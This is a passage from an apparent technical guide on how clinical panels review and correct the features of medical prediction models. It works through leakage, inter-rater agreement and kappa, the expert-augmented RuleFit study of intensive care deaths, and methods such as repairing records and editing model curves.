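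The form omits the question of whether a feature is relevant, because experts can answer it correctly and still miss a serious fault. In *Evaluating Explanatory Capabilities of Machine Learning Models in Medical Diagnostics*, Bobes-Bascarán, Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues (2024) asked oncologists to rate how relevant 27 features were to prescribing chemotherapy for pancreatic cancer. Three of the top-rated features were whether the treatment had worked, whether a new tumour had appeared, and how many days after treatment it had appeared. Nobody can know these things when choosing the treatment. The researchers noticed the problem and left the three out of their recommended set. A panel that had to say when staff learn each value would probably have caught it.

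Leakage can also come from values that staff know before the model makes its prediction. An order for a blood culture, for example, reflects what a doctor already suspects. Lactate is harder to judge because the result is informative but staff also tend to order the test for patients who look ill. A model may learn from the order itself, so the panel should ask how the model treats patients with no result.

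The panel needs to see the curves to judge the direction of a feature's effect on risk. The Münster model gave a higher risk to patients whose hematocrit, the share of red cells in the blood, was between about 25% and 28.5% than to patients just below or above that range. Doctors expect the risk to rise as hematocrit falls, so the team removed the graph.

The question about other hospitals would have been useful to Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Gram-negative bloodstream infection in elderly patients*. Their experts in Sichuan approved procalcitonin, a blood marker of bacterial infection, and it became the most important feature in the model. But the American database the team then used for testing had no procalcitonin results, so the team had to use a simpler model without it. That model's AUC was 0.744, compared with 0.801 in Sichuan for the version that included procalcitonin.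 Other differences between the hospitals may account for part of the drop.

Reviewers who only accept or reject the listed features will not notice a missing one. In *On the role of explanations in machine learning prediction of nonalcoholic steatohepatitis*, Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues (2025) showed medical experts the features automatically selected for a model of fatty liver disease. On the experts' advice, the team dropped white blood cell count and hematocrit, which the experts did not find useful for diagnosis, and height, which body mass index already includes. The team also added cholesterol and waist circumference. An omission can also make other faults harder to find. Hegselmann and colleagues warn that their automatic selection may have discarded important confounders, which the panel then could not recognise.

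### Answering before seeing the model's answer

In the first round, reviewers should work alone, with the feature definitions but without the curves, weights or rankings. They write down whether they expect each feature to raise or lower the risk, whether it belongs in the model, and which other features they expect to find there. Developers then show them the curves, how often the selection algorithm picked each feature, and which correlated features it left out. The reviewers answer again, and the developers keep both sets of answers.

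Hegselmann and colleagues in Münster looked at the curves from the start. They reported that they tended to construct explanations for the curves without clear evidence, and that they relied more on the model when a curve was hard to interpret, which is when an independent opinion is most needed. A doctor who has already written that risk should rise as hematocrit falls will find it much harder to explain away a curve that does something else. The team had no second panel that gave its expectations before seeing the curves, so its experience cannot show how much the order matters. But collecting those expectations first takes little effort, and it cannot be done once the panel has seen the curves.

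A mismatch between the first answer and the curve is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the model is wrong. Doctors would have predicted the opposite of the asthma rule, but the rule described the data correctly.

Reviewers who see the machine's answer may still disagree with each other. For *MamaReason* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 35 cases of a language model's medical reasoning, with an automatic verdict shown for each case. On one yes-or-no question, they gave the same answer in only 22 cases. When a reviewer agreed with the verdict, nobody can tell whether they would have reached it without seeing it.

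### When clinicians only strike features from a ranked list

The most obvious way to involve clinicians is to send them the model's top features and ask which ones to remove. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A Scalable Workflow to Build Machine Learning Classifiers with Clinician-in-the-Loop*, did this for models that search hospital records for patients with ovarian cancer, lung cancer, lupus nephritis (kidney inflammation caused by lupus) or cachexia (severe wasting that cancer can cause). Three clinicians first agreed on the correct diagnosis for about 100 training records per disease. Software then selected features and trained a model. The team sent the clinicians the features with the largest Shapley values, positive or negative, removed those the clinicians judged irrelevant and retrained the model. They repeated this until performance was stable, usually within three rounds.

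For all four diseases, the finished models identified patients better than billing codes did. For ovarian cancer, the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged records that are correct with the share of true cases found, was 0.901 for the model and 0.814 for the codes. The paper credits the clinicians' involvement with improving accuracy, but it does not isolate the effect of removing features. It compares the final models with billing codes, with models that used no written notes, and with models that used other software to read the notes, but not with versions that kept the features the clinicians removed. The clinicians' diagnoses may account for much of the benefit, and the paper does not report which features they removed.

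Asking clinicians whether a feature is relevant can also miss leakage. One of the top surviving features for identifying cachexia was a mention of cachexia in the notes. That is reasonable for finding patients whom the billing codes missed. But Zhang and colleagues also propose using the method for early prediction, where this feature would be leakage, and any clinician would still call it relevant.

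A ranked list also doesn't show the direction of each effect. If importance is split between two correlated features, both may fall below the cut-off, so the panel never sees them. Developers can test whether the panel is checking the features carefully by adding deliberate errors to the list and seeing whether the panel catches them.

### Individual ratings, meetings and Delphi rounds

Individual ratings are the easiest to organise, and averaging them cancels out some personal differences. In *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026), a panel of clinicians rated possible signs of disease that an AI system had found in data from wearable devices. A single clinician's ratings were unreliable because some clinicians were stricter than others, but they agreed on which candidates were better, so the team used the panel's average.

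Averaging reviewers' ratings suits questions of degree, such as how plausible a curve is, but it is a bad way to settle questions of fact. If only one reviewer in five knows that the laboratory has changed its clotting test, averaging will nearly hide that reviewer's objection. Developers should check every factual objection against the records, however few reviewers raise it.

In a meeting, a reviewer can explain a point directly to the others. But a senior doctor who speaks first may sway the rest, and if nobody wrote down an opinion beforehand, the minutes will show only the group's decision. *Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026), which tested AI agents on clinical tasks, describes a sensible compromise. Two senior clinicians independently rated 40 runs without knowing which model had produced them or how it had scored. The researchers calculated agreement from these original ratings, and the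 clinicians settled their differences using standards written in advance.

The Delphi method is meant to let experts exchange views without the pressure of a meeting. They answer a questionnaire anonymously, receive a summary of the group's answers and answer again. According to *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025), anonymity reduces the influence of dominant members, but studies define consensus inconsistently, and the method can lose the conditions attached to an opinion. For example, "keep heart rate, but not for patients on beta-blockers" may be recorded only as a 7 out of 9.

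Lin and colleagues started with 18 features chosen by the lasso or Boruta and used Delphi rounds to reduce them to seven. Thirteen experts rated each feature's importance from 1 to 9, then rated it again about six weeks later after seeing how the group had answered. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W on a scale from 0 to 1, rose only from 0.37 to 0.45. The questionnaire also showed them the lasso weights and Boruta rankings, so even their first ratings were not independent of the algorithms.

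The consensus rule also affected which features were kept. Lin and colleagues kept a feature if the standard deviation of its ratings was at most 15% of the average. This measures agreement, not importance, so a feature that all 13 experts rated 5 would have met the limit. Blood transfusion did not meet it, although 64% of patients with a bloodstream infection had received one, compared with 32% of those without. Lin and colleagues defend dropping it on the grounds that patients need transfusions for many reasons, including surgery and anaemia.

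They also report that the seven-feature model had an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.805 for all 18 features. The 95% interval printed for the 0.805 is 0.725 to 0.757, which excludes it, so at least one of those numbers is probably wrong. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that removing features did no harm.

Most hospitals probably need only collect answers privately and then hold a short meeting about the disagreements. Delphi rounds are worth the extra weeks when the experts work in different places or when junior members are unlikely to contradict senior ones.

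### How much do two reviewers agree?

Suppose two clinicians, A and B, each judge the same 40 features:

| | B approves | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A approves | 24 | 5 | 29 |
| A rejects | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Total | 29 | 11 | 40 |

They agree on 30 of the 40 features, or 75%. But both approve most features, so they would often agree even if they chose at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In the form given in *Visual assessment of movement quality*, it is

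κ = (Pₒ − P_c) / (1 − P_c)

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and P_c the agreement expected by chance. Each clinician approves 29/40 of the features and rejects 11/40, so P_c = (29/40)² + (11/40)² = 0.60. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), which comes to 0.37 before rounding. In other words, chance alone would produce about 24 agreements. The clinicians managed 30, which is six of the 16 further agreements that were possible.

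Reviewers A and B agreed mostly on which features to keep. Of the 16 features that at least one of them wanted to reject, both rejected only six. If the hospital had asked only A, it would have removed 11 features, five of which B would have kept. One reviewer is not enough here, and the ten disputed features need a discussion or a third opinion.

Verbal labels for kappa add little. A value of 0.37 is "fair" on a common scale, where that label covers 0.21 to 0.40, but "poor" on the scale that Nogueira and colleagues use. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* acknowledges that the common scale's categories are arbitrary. The estimate is also imprecise because there are only 40 features, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.7.

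Kappa can be low even when reviewers mostly agree. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, with 52 shared "yes" answers and one shared "no", but kappa was only 0.18. Rearranging the data so that the 53 agreements were 27 "yes" and 26 "no" raised kappa to 0.77. A panel that reviews a mostly sensible list can therefore get a low kappa with few disputes. One adjusted version of kappa, 2Pₒ − 1, always sets chance agreement at one half and gives 0.50 for the 40 features. Developers should report the four counts in the table so that readers can calculate either version.

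The reasons for a disagreement matter more than its effect on kappa. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) had pairs of experts answer questions about the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. On one set of 40 questions, they agreed 75% of the time with a kappa of 0.34, very close to the invented example. In the study's main group of patients, a review of the disagreements found that 39% were between equivalent answers, another 36% were clinically unimportant, and only 8% were clinically significant. Reviewers of features should also write a reason for every rejection, because a developer can check a reason such as "the result arrives too late", whereas "I never use this test" may only describe one doctor's habits.

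### The cost of reviewers

The Münster review took 12 hours of staff time, at about three minutes per graph. At that pace, the panel would have needed about 70 hours to review the 1,423 features the team started with, so the developers set a limit of 100 graphs before the review began. If a panel is to check every feature in a model, reviewers' time therefore limits how many features the model can contain.

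Few papers on explainable AI include a study with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched 18,254 papers from all fields and found such a study in 128 of them, or 0.7%. They searched by keyword, so they may have missed some, and not every paper on a new method needs such a study. Expert checks are also rare in medical research. Hegselmann and colleagues cite a review of 42 studies of explainable AI for health records, of which three reported that experts had confirmed the results. Babakov and colleagues found 11 earlier studies of models for the liver disease they were studying, and none had asked practitioners to assess the model's predictions.

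Even a well-prepared review needs clinicians to take part. *A Two-Level Clinical Novelty Prioritization Framework for Disease Trajectories* (Zheng and Tseng, October 2026) describes a system that ranks sequences of diagnoses by how unusual they are in the medical literature. Zheng and Tseng had prepared 80 cases for clinicians to review, in 40 matched pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring sequences, with the scores hidden and the analysis plan already fixed, but no clinician had yet submitted ratings.

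## A worked review of 126 rules for deaths in intensive care

In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) asked fifteen clinicians to judge 126 groups of intensive care patients without knowing how many in each group had died. The team used the answers to look for faults in the data and to retrain their model, which predicts deaths in intensive care. They published the clinicians' rankings along with the code.

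### From 24,508 patients to 126 rules

The records came from MIMIC-II, a public database of patients whom Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston treated in intensive care between 2001 and 2008. The task was to predict which of 24,508 patients would die in hospital, and the model could use 17 variables common in intensive care scores: age, type of admission, three diseases (AIDS, blood cancer and cancer that has spread) and 12 measurements, such as heart rate, blood pressure and urea. For each measurement, the team took the worst value from the first 24 hours. The diseases came from discharge codes, which a panel might have questioned as possible leakage, although doctors often know about such diseases before the patient arrives.

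The measurements included the Glasgow Coma Scale and the oxygen ratio. The Glasgow Coma Scale scores a patient's responsiveness from 3 (none) to 15 (fully awake). The oxygen ratio is the pressure of oxygen in the arterial blood divided by the share of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. It is roughly 400 to 500 in healthy people and falls when the lungs fail.

The team used RuleFit (Friedman and Popescu, 2008, *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*) to turn the data into statements that clinicians could judge. RuleFit first trains many small decision trees with gradient boosting, then converts each path through a tree into a rule. For example, a path through splits on age, systolic blood pressure and coma score could become the rule "age over 75 and systolic pressure below 80 and coma score below 10". A patient who meets all three conditions gets a 1 for this rule, and everyone else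 gets a 0. The lasso then uses these ones and zeros as features and sets most of their weights to zero. In this study it kept 126 of about 2,000 rules, each with three to five variables.

The finished model adds up the weights of all the rules that a patient meets:

log(risk / (1 − risk)) = c₀ + c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + … + c₁₂₆r₁₂₆

Here rₖ is the patient's 1 or 0 for rule k, and cₖ is the rule's weight. Padmanabhan and colleagues give the example of a heart disease rule, based on age, chest pain and the ECG, that adds 1.2 to the risk score. On the scale above, that would move a patient with a 10% risk to 27%. They warn that such rules can still capture spurious patterns and may not hold up when the data change slightly.

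Using rules did not reduce accuracy here. RuleFit's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 74.4% on the 30% of patients that Gennatas and colleagues had held back, compared with 67.3% for a random forest. Balanced accuracy depends on each model's cut-off, so the real difference may be smaller.

### Rating the rules without seeing the death rates

The fifteen raters were hospital doctors and intensive care clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco. Each received $100 and watched a short video about the website. They saw the rules one at a time, in random order.

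The website described the patients who met each rule rather than listing the rule's cut-offs. It gave the median and range of each variable for these patients, with the same figures for all patients underneath. For example, "Age at most 73.65" appeared as "56.17 (16.01–73.65)". The clinicians then rated how belonging to this group affected a patient's risk of death, on a five-point scale from 1 (greatly lowered) to 5 (greatly raised), with 3 meaning no effect.

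All fifteen answered all 126 questions, taking 41 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds per rule. Together they spent about ten hours, slightly less than the Münster panel spent on 85 graphs. Earlier researchers had asked clinicians to estimate the risk of individual patients, with limited success, and nobody could have rated 24,508 patients this way.

The clinicians rated the patients who met each rule, not the rule's weight in the model. A patient can meet several rules at once. If other rules already raise these patients' predicted risk, the lasso may give a small or even negative weight to a rule whose patients often die. The review therefore mostly checked the patterns in the data. To check the model too, a hospital would need to compare each weight with what clinicians expect.

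### Measuring the gap

The team averaged the fifteen ratings for each rule and ranked the rules from lowest to highest rated risk. They also ranked them by the share of patients in each group who had actually died. The gap is

gap = rank by observed deaths − rank by clinicians' ratings

A negative gap means that the clinicians expected more deaths than the data show, relative to the other rules. Ranks are convenient because a rating of 4 has no exact equivalent as a death rate. But they can exaggerate small differences, since two rules may be many places apart even though their death rates are almost the same.

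Overall, the clinicians judged well. When the team divided the rules into five groups by average rating, observed mortality rose from each group to the next. The team then investigated the 5% of rules with the largest gaps in each direction, six at each end.

One of these rules covered patients with a coma score of 8 or less, a heart rate of at least 93, an oxygen ratio of at least 272 and a urea level no higher than 23. A clinician would picture a deeply unconscious patient with a fast heart rate, and would expect many such patients to die. The gap between the rule's rank by observed deaths and its rank by the clinicians' ratings was −43, as it would be if the rule came 50th by deaths and 93rd by ratings.

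| Main conditions of the rule | Gap | Gennatas and colleagues' explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Coma score of 8 or less, fast heart rate | −43 | Staff had recorded the lowest coma score for intubated patients |
| Aged over 74, coma score of 14 or 15 | −48 | Clinicians overestimated the risk of old age |
| Raised bilirubin and urea, coma score of 9 or more | +37 | Clinicians underestimated the risk of these blood results |
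| High oxygen ratio, fast heart rate | +39 | The ratio indicated who was intubated |

### Coma scores for patients on ventilators

An intubated patient has a tube in the windpipe and is often sedated, so staff cannot properly test the patient's responses. In MIMIC-II, these patients had the lowest possible coma score, which the database's maintainers confirmed when the team asked. That score could therefore mean either that a patient was in a deep coma or that staff could not assess the patient.

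MIMIC-II did not record who was intubated, so the team reconstructed this from MIMIC-III, a later release that includes the same patients. Of 1,236 patients with a coma score below 8 who were not intubated, 28% died, compared with 19% of 6,493 intubated patients. A model that does not separate the two groups learns a risk of about 20%, because the intubated patients outnumber the others by five to one. It would underestimate the risk for a patient who really is in a coma and has no breathing tube.

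The clinicians correctly understood what a low coma score usually means, but it meant something different in this database, and the model had learned that meaning. The team found that earlier papers had largely ignored this problem, although Google Scholar listed more than 10,000 citations of the MIMIC database by the end of 2018.

The miscoding may also explain the large negative gaps for three other rules. These rules combine lower heart rates with coma scores of 13 or less, so they also include intubated patients. Gennatas and colleagues say only that the clinicians expected more deaths in these cases than the data support.

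### Oxygen ratios that nobody had measured

The clinicians rated patients with a high oxygen ratio as fairly safe, as their physiology would suggest, but the data showed more deaths than those ratings implied. The discrepancy arose from the 54% of patients who had no recorded ratio.

The team had filled these gaps with the average of the measured values, 332.6, which is a common way to handle missing data. Two of the disputed rules selected patients with ratios above 336.67 and 342.31. Both cut-offs are just above the average, so the rules excluded every patient with a filled-in value and selected only patients whose measured ratio was high.

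Staff had measured the ratio mostly in patients on ventilators. About 60% of the patients with a measured ratio were intubated, compared with 6% of those without a measurement. Among patients above the lower cut-off, 4.6% of those who were not intubated died, which fits the clinicians' low ratings. But most of the group were intubated, and 13% of those patients died, which brought the death rate for the whole group to about 10%.

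The oxygen ratio was the most important variable both in a random forest that predicted deaths and in another that the team trained to predict the clinicians' answers. But the clinicians considered the ratio a sign of how well the lungs were working, while in the model it was a proxy for having a breathing tube. The team could correctly predict intubation from the other variables for 97% of patients. The importance charts don't show why the ratio mattered, so anyone comparing them would have wrongly concluded that the clinicians and the model agreed.

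Gennatas and colleagues acknowledge that Rich Caruana and Sarah Tan had told them about the problem with filled-in ratios, so the discovery was not due to the rank gap alone. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023) present Caruana and Tan's own work in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*. They trained a generalized additive model on MIMIC-II and saw predicted risk drop sharply at a ratio of about 323, the average in their version of the data, with higher risk on either side. Nothing in the body explains such a narrow dip. They explain it by noting that clinicians often skip the test when a patient seems to be breathing well, so most of the patients at that value were healthier than a measured ratio of 323 would indicate.

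Chen and colleagues point out that the dip hardly affects the model's accuracy, because the prediction is correct for the many patients with filled-in values. The danger is to the few patients whose measured ratio is about 323, because the model gives them the same low risk. More advanced methods of filling in values did not solve the problem, because they also chose ratios that were too low for patients with missing values. They spread these ratios over a wider range, so the model underestimated the risk of more people with poor lung function. A program that searches the curves for spikes at the average flagged four of the 13 continuous variables, including one whose spike the researchers had not noticed by eye.

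A curve can therefore expose this fault without ratings from fifteen clinicians. The ratings also work for combinations of variables, which a separate curve for each variable does not show, but they detect only patterns that clinicians dispute. A rule that selects low oxygen ratios also excludes patients whose values were filled in and selects mainly people on ventilators. Clinicians expect a low ratio to be dangerous, so they might agree with such a rule, and a small gap would hide the same fault.

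### When the clinicians were wrong

In four of the six rules with large positive gaps, the clinicians underestimated the danger of high urea or bilirubin. Other research links both to death in seriously ill patients, so this is probably a real error of judgement. The underestimate may also partly reflect the format, because someone who spends 20 seconds on several numbers is likely to notice a good coma score before a bilirubin of 2.7.

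Gennatas and colleagues also conclude that the clinicians overestimated the risk of old age. In their data, age alone did not put patients over 80 at high risk if their other results were reasonably good. They suggest investigating whether such overestimates affect how doctors treat older patients.

This conclusion is less secure. In both old-age rules, the median oxygen ratio on the clinicians' screen was 332.6, exactly the value the team had used to fill in missing results. Many of those patients had probably never had the test, and most untested patients were breathing without a tube. The clinicians saw a slightly low ratio in someone aged about 81, when the typical patient in the group may have had healthy lungs. Some of their apparent prejudice about age could therefore come from the same fault in the data.

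To find out who was wrong, the team had to contact the people who maintain the database, reconstruct a missing variable and read earlier research. A hospital that copies the method should allow time for this work as well as for the 41 minutes.

### Penalising disputed rules

The team also used the gaps to retrain the model automatically. The ordinary lasso charges every rule the same price per unit of weight. Expert-augmented machine learning charges more for rules that clinicians dispute. In its basic form, it chooses the weights that minimise

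prediction error + λ × Σ (|gapₖ| / sₖ) × |cₖ|

where sₖ is the standard deviation of the clinicians' ratings for rule k, a measure of how much they disagreed with one another. If λ is zero, the formula ignores the clinicians. If λ is very large, only rules with no gap at all keep any weight.

Suppose two rules each have a gap of 40 places. The clinicians' ratings of the first have a standard deviation of 0.5, so its penalty is 40 / 0.5 = 80. Their ratings of the second varied more, with a standard deviation of 1, so its penalty is 40. This makes sense because a consensus against the data is better evidence of a fault than a split opinion. But a very small standard deviation produces a very large penalty, and if all fifteen clinicians chose the same answer, the formula would divide by zero.

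Gennatas and colleagues therefore also tried a gentler version, which multiplies each rule's ridge penalty by

1 + γ × |gapₖ| / (sₖ + 4 × s_max)

where s_max is the largest standard deviation for any rule and γ sets how much the gaps count. If s_max is 1.2, the fractions for the two rules are 40 / 5.3 = 7.5 and 40 / 5.8 = 6.9. Disagreement among the clinicians can never reduce this fraction by more than 20%, so in this version it hardly matters.

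Both formulas assume that the clinicians are right, so they shrink the rules about urea and bilirubin, where the data were probably correct, just as they shrink the rule about coma scores. They also leave the miscoded scores in the records. The penalty is most useful for disputes that remain unexplained after the team has investigated them.

### Old data, recoded data and later patients

For the main results, the team used a simpler version that removes the most disputed rules. They sorted the rules by the size of the gap, removed them in stages, and tested each model on three sets of patients.

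Removing rules made predictions worse on held-out patients from MIMIC-II, which was expected because the lasso had selected the rules to fit this kind of data.

The team ran two harder tests with MIMIC-III. It contains the MIMIC-II patients, but many of their values were regenerated from the original records, so heart rate, for example, has a different distribution. It also contains new patients from 2008 to 2012, after the hospital changed its record software. On both sets, the models without the most disputed rules had higher AUCs than the full model. The improvement disappeared when the team kept only the 53 rules with the smallest gaps, because too little of the model was left.

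The team suggests that clinicians could rate all 2,000 candidate rules so that more good ones would survive. At 20 seconds per rule, that would take each clinician about 11 hours.

The reduced model also needed fewer training patients. Its performance on MIMIC-III levelled off after about 400, compared with about 800 for the full set of rules. These samples served only to set the weights of rules that RuleFit had already found in about 17,000 patients, so the result does not show that a hospital with 400 patients could build such a model. When the team both trained and tested on MIMIC-III, removing the disputed rules had no such benefit.

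At the largest training size, 6,400 patients, the reduced model's advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.001). This result is based on repeated samples of patients from one hospital, so it is evidence that the advantage was consistent there, but not that it would appear elsewhere. The regenerated records don't provide that evidence either, because they use new coding but include no new patients.

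Choosing the penalty is difficult for the same reason. If developers choose λ using held-back patients from the same source, the clinicians' input only makes predictions worse, so with enough data they will end up setting λ to zero. Gennatas and colleagues say developers need one independent set of patients to choose the penalty and another to test the result, ideally from different hospitals. Their experiments show that some amount of pruning helps on changed data, but without such sets they could not test a way to choose the amount in advance.

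### Later uses of the method

The closest replication comes from a group at the same university that includes Gennatas. In *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (2025), Digitale, Franzon and colleagues predicted whether a child in intensive care would be successfully taken off a ventilator 12 hours later. They trained the model in one children's unit and tested it there and in a second unit of the same health system. RuleFit produced 46 rules, and 25 clinicians, including nurses and respiratory therapists, rated them in about 20 minutes.

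| Disputed rules removed | AUC, same unit | AUC, other unit |
|---|---|---|
| None (original RuleFit model) | 0.817 | 0.791 |
| 1 | 0.814 | 0.797 |
| 3 | 0.814 | 0.799 |
| 7 | 0.810 | 0.797 |
| 10 | 0.808 | 0.795 |

The pattern resembles the Boston results. Removing rules did not help where the model was trained but did help elsewhere, and it helped less when too many were removed. But the gain is tiny, and Digitale and colleagues say it is unlikely to matter clinically. They had no independent data for choosing how many rules to remove, so they reported every version. They also refitted the weights by ridge regression after removing rules, which may account for some of the improvement.

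The most disputed rule covered children who had been on a ventilator for only 12 hours and were slightly less sedated than average. It ranked lowest of the 46 in the training data, where no child in the group came off the ventilator successfully at the predicted time, but the clinicians ranked it 43rd from the bottom. The group's success rate was 20% among the test patients and 40% in the other unit, so the zero in the training data was partly due to chance. The team suspects that the clinicians also misread the question and imagined children whom doctors already considered ready to breathe alone after 12 hours.

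Agreement among raters can strongly affect the penalty. One rule had a gap of only 15 places, but nearly all the clinicians said the rule made no difference, so the standard deviation was 0.41 and the penalty score was 37. Another rule had a larger gap of 22 places but a lower score of 21, because its standard deviation was 1.06. Reviewing the gaps revealed no major fault in the data. This may be because the data were sound, or because any faults matched what the clinicians expected.

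In *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave experts much more influence. Their system, developed in Guangzhou, warns of dangerous falls in blood pressure or blood oxygen. They extracted 3,198 rules from a random forest and used the lasso to select 389. Three clinicians scored how plausible each rule was, and the team combined these scores with the rules' accuracy to reduce the list to 180. A panel of 15 experts then looked at the cases that had triggered each rule and changed its conditions, settling disagreements by majority vote.

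The F1 score on test patients from the same hospital rose from 0.52 with 389 rules to 0.56 with the final 180. The team also readjusted the rules' thresholds after the experts' changes, so the experts' judgement may not account for the whole increase. On MIMIC-III patients, the final system scored 0.53 and the random forest at most 0.48. Wang and colleagues do not report how the 389 unrevised rules performed on those patients, so we can't tell whether the experts improved the system's performance at another hospital. The final system caught 41% of the events there, with a median warning of 20 minutes. The forest at its best-scoring threshold caught 44% with 40 minutes' warning, but raised more false alarms.

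The Guangzhou rules have about nine conditions each, compared with three to five variables in Boston. A clinician can probably judge whether falling blood pressure with a rising heart rate is a bad sign, but not whether nine thresholds together describe a high-risk group.

In *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (2026), clinicians help shape the features from the start. An AI agent searches patients' notes for possible predictors and phrases each as a yes-or-no question, which becomes a feature in a simple linear model. Clinicians review the model after every round and tell the agent what to change. The resulting models of kidney injury and brain injury performed better than existing approaches and generalized better across hospitals and time periods. Clinicians can correct a badly worded question immediately, which a five-point rating does not allow. But they see the model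 before they comment on it, so their comments are not independent of what it has learned.

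## Correcting a model that relies on the wrong feature

When a panel disputes a feature, the developers can correct the records, remove the feature, constrain its effect to a sensible direction, rebalance the mix of patients in the training data, or penalise the model during training for relying on it. The hospital can also restrict the model to uses in which the feature does no harm, or keep the feature because the panel may be mistaken. The right choice depends mostly on why the feature predicts the outcome, so the developers should find that out before they change anything.

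### Repairing the records

If the records are wrong, repairing them is usually the best option, because it removes the cause and helps every later model. In the Boston intensive care data, staff had given intubated patients the lowest coma score. Marking those scores as missing and adding a feature for intubation is better than deleting the coma score, which would discard useful information about everyone else. A faulty label, such as the cost of care used as a measure of illness, also needs repair at the source.

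Repairs are slow and may need information from elsewhere, as when the Boston team looked up intubation in a later release of the database. The repair must also cover the live system. If developers correct the old records but ward staff keep entering the lowest score for every sedated patient, the same score will mean different things in training and on the ward.

### Keeping the feature or restricting the model

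The panel is sometimes wrong about a pattern that the records show correctly, as the Boston clinicians probably were about urea and bilirubin. Removing such a feature makes predictions worse for no benefit. But most surprising patterns in a model are not discoveries. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, asked GPT-6 Astra to examine eight models that predict death or disability after a stroke and list every relationship that a doctor would not expect. It listed 601. In patients who joined the stroke trial later, 11% of these had a statistically significant effect in the stated direction, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. All 17 well-established relationships in the comparison passed the same test.

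Such a test misses some real but weak effects, and most of the 601 were probably minor compared with the features a panel argues about. Still, developers who want to keep a surprising feature should first show that its effect holds in patients the model has not seen. A feature that passes may still be unsafe, as the asthma rule would probably have passed because later patients with asthma would have received the same fast care.

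If a pattern is real but dangerous, the hospital can restrict how it uses the model. For example, it could use the pneumonia model for everyone except people with asthma. This takes no retraining, and the software can enforce it by showing no score for excluded patients, which is safer than a warning in a manual. But someone has to identify every affected group, which the pneumonia team could not do for its neural network.

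A restriction is also useless when the excluded patients are the ones who need the model. The X-ray model that relied on chest drains did worst on patients without a drain. If a hospital excluded those patients, it would be using the model only to find collapsed lungs in people doctors had already treated.

### Why deleting a feature can fail

The obvious correction is to delete the feature. This works for a late billing code if nothing else in the record carries the same information, but often something else does.

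Suppose 100 of 1,000 pneumonia patients have asthma, and fast treatment keeps their death rate at 5%, compared with 11% for the others. The developers delete asthma, but the model still uses the medication list, which includes an inhaler for 80 of the 100 patients with asthma and 45 of the other 900. About nine of these 125 inhaler users die, or 7%, compared with 11% of everyone else, so the model predicts a lower risk for patients with inhalers. It still underestimates the danger of sending most asthma patients home, and now does the same for the 45 inhaler users with other lung diseases, who never got the fast treatment. Deleting asthma also removed the feature that made the problem easy for the panel to see.

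Developers can look for proxies for a deleted feature by training a second model to predict that feature from the remaining ones. In the Boston study, such a model could predict from the other variables which patients were intubated.

Removing a wrong feature is even harder when it is a word, because the surrounding text can convey the same information. In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) used notes from the day of spine surgery to predict which of 1,956 patients would go home the next day. Shapley values showed that their language model relied heavily on words such as "discharge" and its abbreviation "dc". The team hid the words that were both influential and on a prepared list of discharge terms, then retrained the model. In the paper's example, the note "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled" loses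 only the word "tomorrow", so a reader can still tell that the patient is about to leave.

The retrained model gave more cautious probabilities that were closer to the actual frequencies, but it correctly predicted fewer of the next-day discharges and did not consistently rank patients better. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that a model can infer hidden words from their context, and that some of the words they hid may reflect legitimate planning. Whether a surgeon's plan counts as leakage depends on who uses the prediction. A bed manager who wants to know how many beds will be free tomorrow should use the plan, but a model that advises the surgeon would only be repeating the surgeon's own plan.

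### Fixing a direction or editing a curve

In a generalized additive model, clinicians can directly edit the curve that relates a feature to the predicted risk. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool for doing this. In its example, doctors redraw the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia between the ages of 81 and 87 so that it rises gradually. The tool immediately shows how the edit changes the model's performance and which patients it affects. It also keeps a history of edits, where doctors can record their reasons and undo changes.

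The tool can force a stretch of a curve to move in only one direction. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) explains that it does this with isotonic regression, which finds the one-directional curve closest to the original, giving more weight to values that more patients have. Suppose a lactate curve is 0.5 for a band with 100 patients and 0.3 for the next higher band, which has 300. If the curve is not allowed to fall, both bands get the weighted average, (100 × 0.5 + 300 × 0.3) / 400 = 0.35, which is closer to the larger band's original value.

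Developers can impose a similar rule on decision trees during training by rejecting any split that would make predicted risk fall as lactate rises. The rule has to be medically right, though. Liu and Yang note that blood pressure has a U-shaped relationship with outcome in their stroke data, so a rule that risk must rise with blood pressure would be wrong.

Constraining a feature during training can fail in the same way as deleting it, because the model may learn the forbidden pattern through other features. Editing a curve after training leaves the other curves unchanged. It is therefore often better to keep asthma in the model during training, so that its curve captures most of the misleading effect, and then edit that curve. Correlated features such as inhalers may still have captured some of the effect, so the panel should check their curves too.

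Choosing the new value for asthma's effect is harder. Setting it to zero would mean that asthma makes no difference, which no lung doctor believes. A positive value would be a guess, because the data contain no outcomes for patients treated at home. The edit will probably also lower the AUC on test patients from the same hospitals, because those patients did get the fast care, but that drop doesn't justify undoing the edit.

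### Rebalancing the training patients

A model is less likely to rely on a shortcut that no longer predicts the label in its training data. Developers can remove the correlation by training the model more often on the rare combinations, such as a collapsed lung without a chest drain, or a drain without a collapsed lung.

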